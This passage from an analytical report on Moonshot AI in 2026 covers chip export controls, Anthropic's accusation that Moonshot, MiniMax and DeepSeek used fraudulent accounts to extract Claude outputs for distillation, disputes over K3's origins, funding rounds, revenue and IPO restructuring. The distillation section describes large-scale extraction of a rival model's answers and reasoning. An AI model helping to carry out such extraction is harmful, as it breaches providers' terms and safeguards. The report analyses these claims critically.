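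Moonshot probably used some Blackwell chips for K3, since The Information's sources support that part of Kratsios's account. Whether this broke the law is much less certain, because that depends on who owned the chips, where they were and when.

### What Washington has done since

The November rule is the main official response so far, and it applies to all Chinese companies. Reports up to early December describe no penalty against Moonshot. The US could add Moonshot to the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it US technology. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported in June that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and other companies to the list, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

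The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, putting the principle of the November rule into law. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed International. Authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang's report does not connect Megaspeed with Moonshot.

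### Anthropic's accusation and Moonshot's share of it

The first public distillation accusation against Moonshot came five months before Kratsios's post. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models to improve their own. (Anthropic is the accuser, although one summary of the dispute has the roles reversed.) The most quoted figures, over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, cover all three companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate figures for exchanges:

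| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% |

Anthropic attributes "hundreds" of the accounts to Moonshot, which is at most a few per cent of the total. The exchanges focused on using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and understanding images. Anthropic says Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. It identified Moonshot partly by matching details attached to the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

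That evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has not published the records. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and has long supported export controls, and it used the accusation to argue for them in its statement. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Moonshot distilled nine of its own models into K3, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their models into smaller ones. It accuses the three companies of breaking its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Fortune (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic's statement does not mention corporate law. A breach of terms can lead to a lawsuit or a closed account, but not every use of a competitor's output is theft.

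The practice appears to be widespread in China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other Chinese documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output for training. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it doesn't show what any particular Kimi model was trained on.

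### Did K3 copy Claude Fable 5?

In July, Kratsios claimed more specifically that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" for "large scale distillation against US models". He distinguished this from legitimate distillation. According to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had incorporated Fable 5's outputs, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

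Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied with a joke about the dates. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days. (Moonshot's official release date for K3 was 16 July.)

Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3's training, since a run of that size takes weeks or months and K3's came before its reinforcement learning. But a developer can add another model's answers in a matter of days at the end of training. Xia's reply also covers only Fable, whereas Anthropic's February complaint concerned earlier Claude models. Moonshot could have used those earlier models for K3 even if Kratsios named the wrong model.

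China's government rejected the American claims and insisted that the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence, and some emphasised K3's technical innovations.

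Those innovations are good evidence against the idea that K3 is simply a copy. A model's answers do not reveal how its layers are arranged, so Moonshot could not have got Kimi Delta Attention or Attention Residuals by asking Claude questions. It had also tested or published both before Fable came out. But these designs reveal little about where K3 learned to write code or use tools, the skills Anthropic says Moonshot was after.

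The amount of text involved gives a rough idea of what distillation could contribute. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, which is generous for anything but agent work, they came to 34 billion tokens:

34 billion ÷ 15.5 trillion ≈ 0.2% of K2's training text

This is far too little to teach a model most of what it knows. But a few million good examples of an agent at work can make a large difference in later training, and they would have saved Moonshot some of the work of simulating its own.

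K3's results are consistent with Moonshot having borrowed agent skills from Claude, but they do not prove it. The model did best in coding and web research and worst in physics and expert knowledge, a pattern that heavy reinforcement learning on coding tasks would also produce. K3 beat Fable 5 on some tests, which imitation alone would not easily explain.

Based on the public evidence, distillation probably saved Moonshot time and money on agent skills, while its own research accounts for the model's design and much of its efficiency. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about Chinese developers in general, arguing that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A more exact estimate of how much distillation helped Moonshot would require Moonshot's training data or Anthropic's records.

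### Did the US restrict chips but leave capital alone?

Constantin (2026) argues in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that Washington restricted China's access to chips but not to capital, so Moonshot could raise billions and train on Nvidia hardware anyway. She points to the Western banks working on its planned IPO.

Export controls apply only to goods and technology, but the US restricts investment separately. The Treasury's outbound investment programme, in force since 2 January 2025, bars US investors from buying into private Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires them to report investments in companies whose models exceed 10²³. The ban covers models meant for military use or mass surveillance however many operations their training took. In December 2025, two weeks before the Series C, Congress wrote the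 programme into law and told the Treasury to expand it.

K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the reporting threshold but below the ban. K3 reaches the ban at this number of training tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion

Moonshot had already trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 almost certainly passed the limit. An American fund could perhaps have joined the Series C on the basis of K2 and reported the investment, though knowing Moonshot's plans for K3 might have ruled that out. After K3, it would almost certainly have been illegal for an American fund to buy new shares privately.

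Moonshot's known investors are Chinese internet companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, and investment firms based in China, such as IDG Capital and HongShan. None is an American fund, although HongShan belonged to the American firm Sequoia until 2023. American money may still have reached Moonshot indirectly, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Chinese venture firms have raised dollar funds from American pension funds and university endowments. The Treasury's rule limits new commitments of this kind but has exceptions, including for small passive stakes. Lists of Moonshot's shareholders name the venture firms but not the investors whose money they manage.

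If Constantin means that US policy ignored capital, she is wrong, but she is right that it did not leave Moonshot short of money. The rule may have kept American funds out, but Chinese companies and investment firms supplied several billion dollars. Blocking American investors works poorly against a company with enough willing investors at home, whereas no Chinese supplier could easily replace Nvidia's best chips.

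Her argument will become stronger if Moonshot lists. The Treasury's rule exempts shares that trade on a stock exchange, including foreign exchanges, so an American fund that could not buy Moonshot's shares privately could buy them in Hong Kong once trading began.

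## From a $35 billion valuation to a planned listing, July to December 2026

In late July 2026, Moonshot closed the funding round it had opened in June at a valuation of $31.5 billion before new money. Investors put in $3.5 billion, valuing the company at $35 billion. The $45.2 billion in the title of the Bloomberg report *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) is this valuation in Singapore dollars.

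Moonshot had asked for only $1 billion to $2 billion. K3 came out during the round, after the price was known, so its success increased the amount raised but not the price. Buyers also had good reason to expect a quick gain. On 22 July, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that Moonshot would seek a valuation of up to $50 billion in its next round, 43% more than the $35 billion valuation of the round then closing. A Shanghai Securities News report, 东方财富网's *Pre-IPO融资或提前完成 月之暗面加速冲击上市* (2026), said that demand was several times the target and that Moonshot closed the round early.

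The next round, the last before a planned IPO, was due to start in August but opened in July at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion. Moonshot has not disclosed the size of the round. It was supposed to close on 27 August, but 东方财富网's *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资 正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026) reported its completion only on 6 October. The article gives a valuation of about $50 billion without specifying whether this includes the new money. It probably doesn't, because the reports from July to September call the figure a pre-money valuation.

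The June opening and the July closing were almost certainly one round, since $31.5 billion plus $3.5 billion is exactly $35 billion, though the same article counts them as two. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gives Moonshot's total funding as over $5.5 billion, which covers only the May and July rounds. Including earlier rounds, the company had raised at least $8.2 billion before its last round.

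### What a Series C share gained

Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion in December 2025 to $50 billion, or 11.6-fold, but a Series C investor did not make 11.6 times their money. As with the earlier rounds, the gain excludes new investors' cash, so each step is the new pre-money valuation divided by the previous post-money one:

July: $31.5 billion ÷ $20 billion = 1.575

October: $50 billion ÷ $35 billion = 1.43

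Multiplying all the steps since December gives the total gain. It depends on what happened in early 2026, when existing backers invested $700 million at a valuation of either $4.8 billion or $10 billion. A second $700 million may have followed at $10 billion or more. The table treats all these valuations as pre-money.

| Round | $4.8 billion, then a second $700 million at $10 billion | $4.8 billion, no second sum | $10 billion, no second sum |
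|---|---|---|---|
| February | 4.8 ÷ 4.3 = 1.12 | 4.8 ÷ 4.3 = 1.12 | 10 ÷ 4.3 = 2.33 |
| February to March | 10 ÷ 5.5 = 1.82 | – | – |
| May | 18 ÷ 10.7 = 1.68 | 18 ÷ 5.5 = 3.27 | 18 ÷ 10.7 = 1.68 |
| July | 1.575 | 1.575 | 1.575 |
| October | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| **Total gain** | **7.7 times** | **8.2 times** | **8.8 times** |

If the $50 billion included, say, $3 billion of new money, the last step would be 47 ÷ 35 = 1.34, and the totals would fall to between 7.2 and 8.3. Shares issued to staff would lower them a little further. After nine months, a Series C share was therefore worth roughly seven to nine times its original price. Moonshot's share price had risen by about 15% in the sixteen months before the Series C.

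IDG Capital bought 3.5% of the company for $150 million in the Series C, and the rounds up to July had diluted that holding to between 2.3% and 2.6%. By the table's figures, the stake would be worth about $1.15 billion to $1.3 billion, compared with $1.74 billion if it had grown 11.6 times.

This is still a paper gain, because IDG could not necessarily sell a stake that large at the last round's price.

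### Revenue after K3

Moonshot's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in August, up from $300 million in June, according to Sacra. The August figure equals about $83 million for the month. In July, the Japanese bank Nomura had expected Moonshot to reach $1 billion only at the end of the year, DoNews reports.

Demand may have been even higher just after the launch. One person told Bloomberg in late July that daily sales had risen at least sixfold since K3 came out. Six times June's rate would be $1.8 billion a year, so either the surge faded or the person was comparing sales with a slower period. Moonshot also paused new subscriptions from 19 July, which probably reduced its revenue.

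Moonshot told investors that it hoped to reach $2 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026). Revenue would have to grow about 19% a month from August to December, compared with about 83% a month between June and August. Even if Moonshot meets the target, its revenue for the whole of 2026 will be only around $700 million. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $83 million in August to $167 million in December, those five months will bring in about $600 million, and the company probably earned less than $150 million in the first seven months.

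Most of this growth seems to have come from abroad. Sacra reports that more than 70% of new users after K3's launch were outside China. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said in July that API sales made up about 70% of revenue and that most API customers were data platforms.

At $50 billion, investors were paying 50 times annualised revenue, about half the multiple they had usually paid between February and June. The earlier test of a 25% annual return for five years, followed by a sale at ten times revenue, now requires this much revenue in 2031:

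$50 billion × 1.25⁵ ÷ 10 ≈ $15 billion

This is more than Zhipu's prospectus forecasts for the entire Chinese market in 2030. But because Moonshot's sales had grown faster than its valuation, reaching that figure from $1 billion would take growth of about 72% a year, compared with the 83% a year that the $20 billion valuation required from June's revenue.

### Can an open-weight model pay?

Dina argues that it is proving hard to make money from open-weight AI. Companies that host Kimi models can undercut Moonshot because they have no training costs to recover. After K3's release, an OpenAI executive called open models a form of "decelerationism", arguing that they reduce the return on leading models and so discourage investment in research. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in this argument.

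Huang replied that open-weight models do not have to be cheap. He said that demand for K3 exceeded supply around the world and that Moonshot would keep publishing its models. K3's sales partly support him. Its output tokens cost nearly four times as much as K2.6's, yet revenue more than tripled between June and August.

K3's size also protects Moonshot. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for running the model, which would cost about $7.5 million at the roughly $940,000 per eight-chip server estimated for the disputed Qingyang deal. Most customers will therefore pay someone else to run K3, and what matters for Moonshot is its share of that money.

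K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. Companies that run K3 for internal use are exempt, as are products in which the model is only one part of a feature. Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller platforms and is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

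Reports of those talks disagree about how revenue would be split. Sacra writes that Moonshot wants up to 30% of the cloud companies' revenue from K3, while DoNews writes that the cloud companies would get up to 30%. Both cite Reuters. Sacra's version makes more sense, because the cloud companies would supply the chips and electricity and could hardly cover those costs with 30% of sales.

Such a deal could be worth more to Moonshot than it appears from the percentage alone. Suppose customers spend $100 on K3. If Moonshot serves them itself at MiniMax's 2025 gross margin of 23%, it keeps $23 after direct costs. If Microsoft serves them and pays a 30% share, Moonshot gets $30 and needs no chips. American cloud companies can also buy the Nvidia chips that export controls keep from Moonshot. But Moonshot gains only if the deal brings in new customers or its own margin is below 30%. If its margin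 is 50%, it loses $20 for every $100 that moves to Microsoft.

The cloud companies also have alternatives. Sacra notes that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have overtaken K3's July results, and a 30% charge makes those models more attractive to a host. October's price cut for K3.1 Pro may reflect lower costs, but the sceptics would also expect a cut once competitors caught up.

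K3 has shown that an open-weight model can bring in a lot of revenue. Outsiders won't know whether it can make a profit until Moonshot discloses its margin and losses in an IPO prospectus.

### From "no hurry" to a filing

About eight months after Yang told staff that there was no hurry to list, Moonshot reportedly filed for an IPO.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March | Early talks with the investment banks CICC and Goldman Sachs |
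| May | Moonshot tells shareholders it will dismantle its offshore holding structure |
| July | It asks shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing, possibly within six months |
| 3 August | It denies that it will file for an IPO that month |
| Early September | It reportedly files confidentially in Hong Kong |
| 10 September | Reports of a possible second listing in Shanghai |
| October | Preparations for first talks with IPO investors; listing planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
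| November | The restructuring is still under way |

LatePost reported on 2 September that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO. Moonshot said it had no comment and nothing to disclose, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). A confidential filing lets the exchange examine a draft prospectus before the public sees it, so Moonshot's accounts remained private.

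Estimates of how much the company would raise changed within days. Reuters reported $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). On 4 September, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) reported a target of up to $5 billion. It listed Bank of America as overall coordinator, with CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs also involved. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, new shareholders would own between 5.7% (3 ÷ 53) and 9.1% (5 ÷ 55) of the company. Neither the valuation nor the amount is final.

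Either sum would be several times what Zhipu and MiniMax raised in January. It would also be close to or above Moonshot's largest known private round, $3.5 billion, so it was no longer clear that private investors would provide more than an IPO, as Yang had argued.

The Shanghai listing is the least certain part of the plan. According to DoNews' summary of a South China Morning Post report, Moonshot might sell shares on the STAR Market after listing in Hong Kong. The sources cited weak prices for AI shares in Hong Kong and a long queue of applicants as possible reasons for this. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) also mentions Moonshot's need for cash.

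### Why list with billions in the bank?

Moonshot was not running out of money. It had about $1.4 billion at the end of 2025 and raised at least $6.2 billion more by the end of July 2026. Even if it had spent $1 billion in those seven months, well above the highest rate considered earlier, it would have had more than $6 billion left. Another round was already open.

The most common explanation for the IPO is demand for K3, since Moonshot needs more chips to serve more customers. In July, though, the company was shorter of chips than of cash. An IPO would help it reserve capacity years ahead or pay the high prices that export controls cause, but it would not make the best chips legal to buy or undo the November rule on renting them abroad.

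Competition for money and staff is probably a stronger reason. DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money before, raised $7.4 billion in June and planned to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) cites some reports suggesting that DeepSeek did so partly to keep its researchers, because rivals were offering them stock options. Moonshot's staff, unlike those at Zhipu and MiniMax, still had no public market for their shares.

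The company also had reason to move quickly. Zhipu's market value fell from $128 billion on 22 June to about $66 billion in early September, so Moonshot could no longer depend on the prices that had lifted its own valuation in the spring. Its reputation also depended on its latest model, so it would get a better price while that model was ahead. K3 lost its lead among open-weight models within about three months, though K3.1 Pro later regained it.

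However, K3 cannot have been the original reason for listing. Bloomberg's sources said in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* that Moonshot was preparing its IPO before the model came out and judged the time right once annualised revenue reached $300 million in June. Private investors were also still interested, since the July round drew several times its target. Moonshot probably wanted a lasting way to raise money and a market for its shares, and K3 gave it a good opportunity to seek both.

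New allegations could still hurt the price. The Information reported in October that outputs from OpenAI's Astra model helped to develop K3.1 Pro, and Sacra lists the report as a risk to the IPO. Moonshot had not publicly addressed the claim.

### Dismantling the offshore holding structure

Moonshot's early investors backed a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet and telecoms businesses, so this kind of parent controls the Chinese company, known as a variable interest entity (VIE), through contracts instead of owning its shares. This structure lets foreign funds invest in dollars and the parent later sell shares abroad. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong this way in January 2026.

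China's securities regulator must approve such listings because it treats Hong Kong as an overseas market. It has never formally banned VIEs, but it asks companies to prove that they need one. The AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) counts only 28 VIEs among 470 filings in a little over three years. Between mid-February and mid-April 2026, the regulator approved no further VIE listings, and no company with a VIE applied. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* reports that Moonshot told shareholders in May that it had decided to drop the structure, after Beijing had made clear that an exemption was unlikely.

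Regulators are concerned about money leaving China, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to restructure corporate framework for HK IPO*. They are also concerned about control, because a developer of large models holds a lot of data and must follow Chinese rules on algorithms and security, which is harder with a foreign parent. The Financial Times reported in August that Moonshot was also bringing in state-backed investors to help win approval, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*. The restructuring would make it easier for them to invest, because state shareholders need special approval to invest through an offshore company, according to Caixin's digest.

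The Wall Street Journal described the plan on 13 November, according to a summary by 凤凰网. Moonshot would buy back early investors' shares in the Cayman parent, the investors would put the money into the main Chinese company, and Moonshot would wind down the parent. Investors might still be able to make dollar transactions through an entity outside the mainland.

The difficulty is the buyback price. If outside investors own 60% of the parent, for example, buying them out at a $50 billion valuation would take $30 billion, several times the total Moonshot has raised. The company would have to pay far less than the shares are worth, perhaps what they originally cost, or move investors in stages, reusing the same cash. A low price is fair only if each investor receives the same percentage of the Chinese company in return. A high price could leave investors with a tax bill before they have sold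 anything. Dollar funds also need to know how they will eventually get their money out of China.

Moonshot missed its first deadline. Dina reported in July that the company would finish the work by the end of the month, but sources told the South China Morning Post in September that it was incomplete, and the Wall Street Journal described it as unfinished in November. By early October, however, Moonshot had become a joint-stock company, the form it needs to sell shares directly in Hong Kong. StepFun had made the same change in April.

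According to Caixin's digest, dismantling a VIE takes an estimated six to twelve months, plus time for official review. Counting from May, Moonshot would finish between November 2026 and May 2027. A listing in the first quarter of 2027 is therefore possible but leaves little room for delay. Moonshot also still has to obtain the regulator's approval and settle or disclose the dispute over Recurrent AI.
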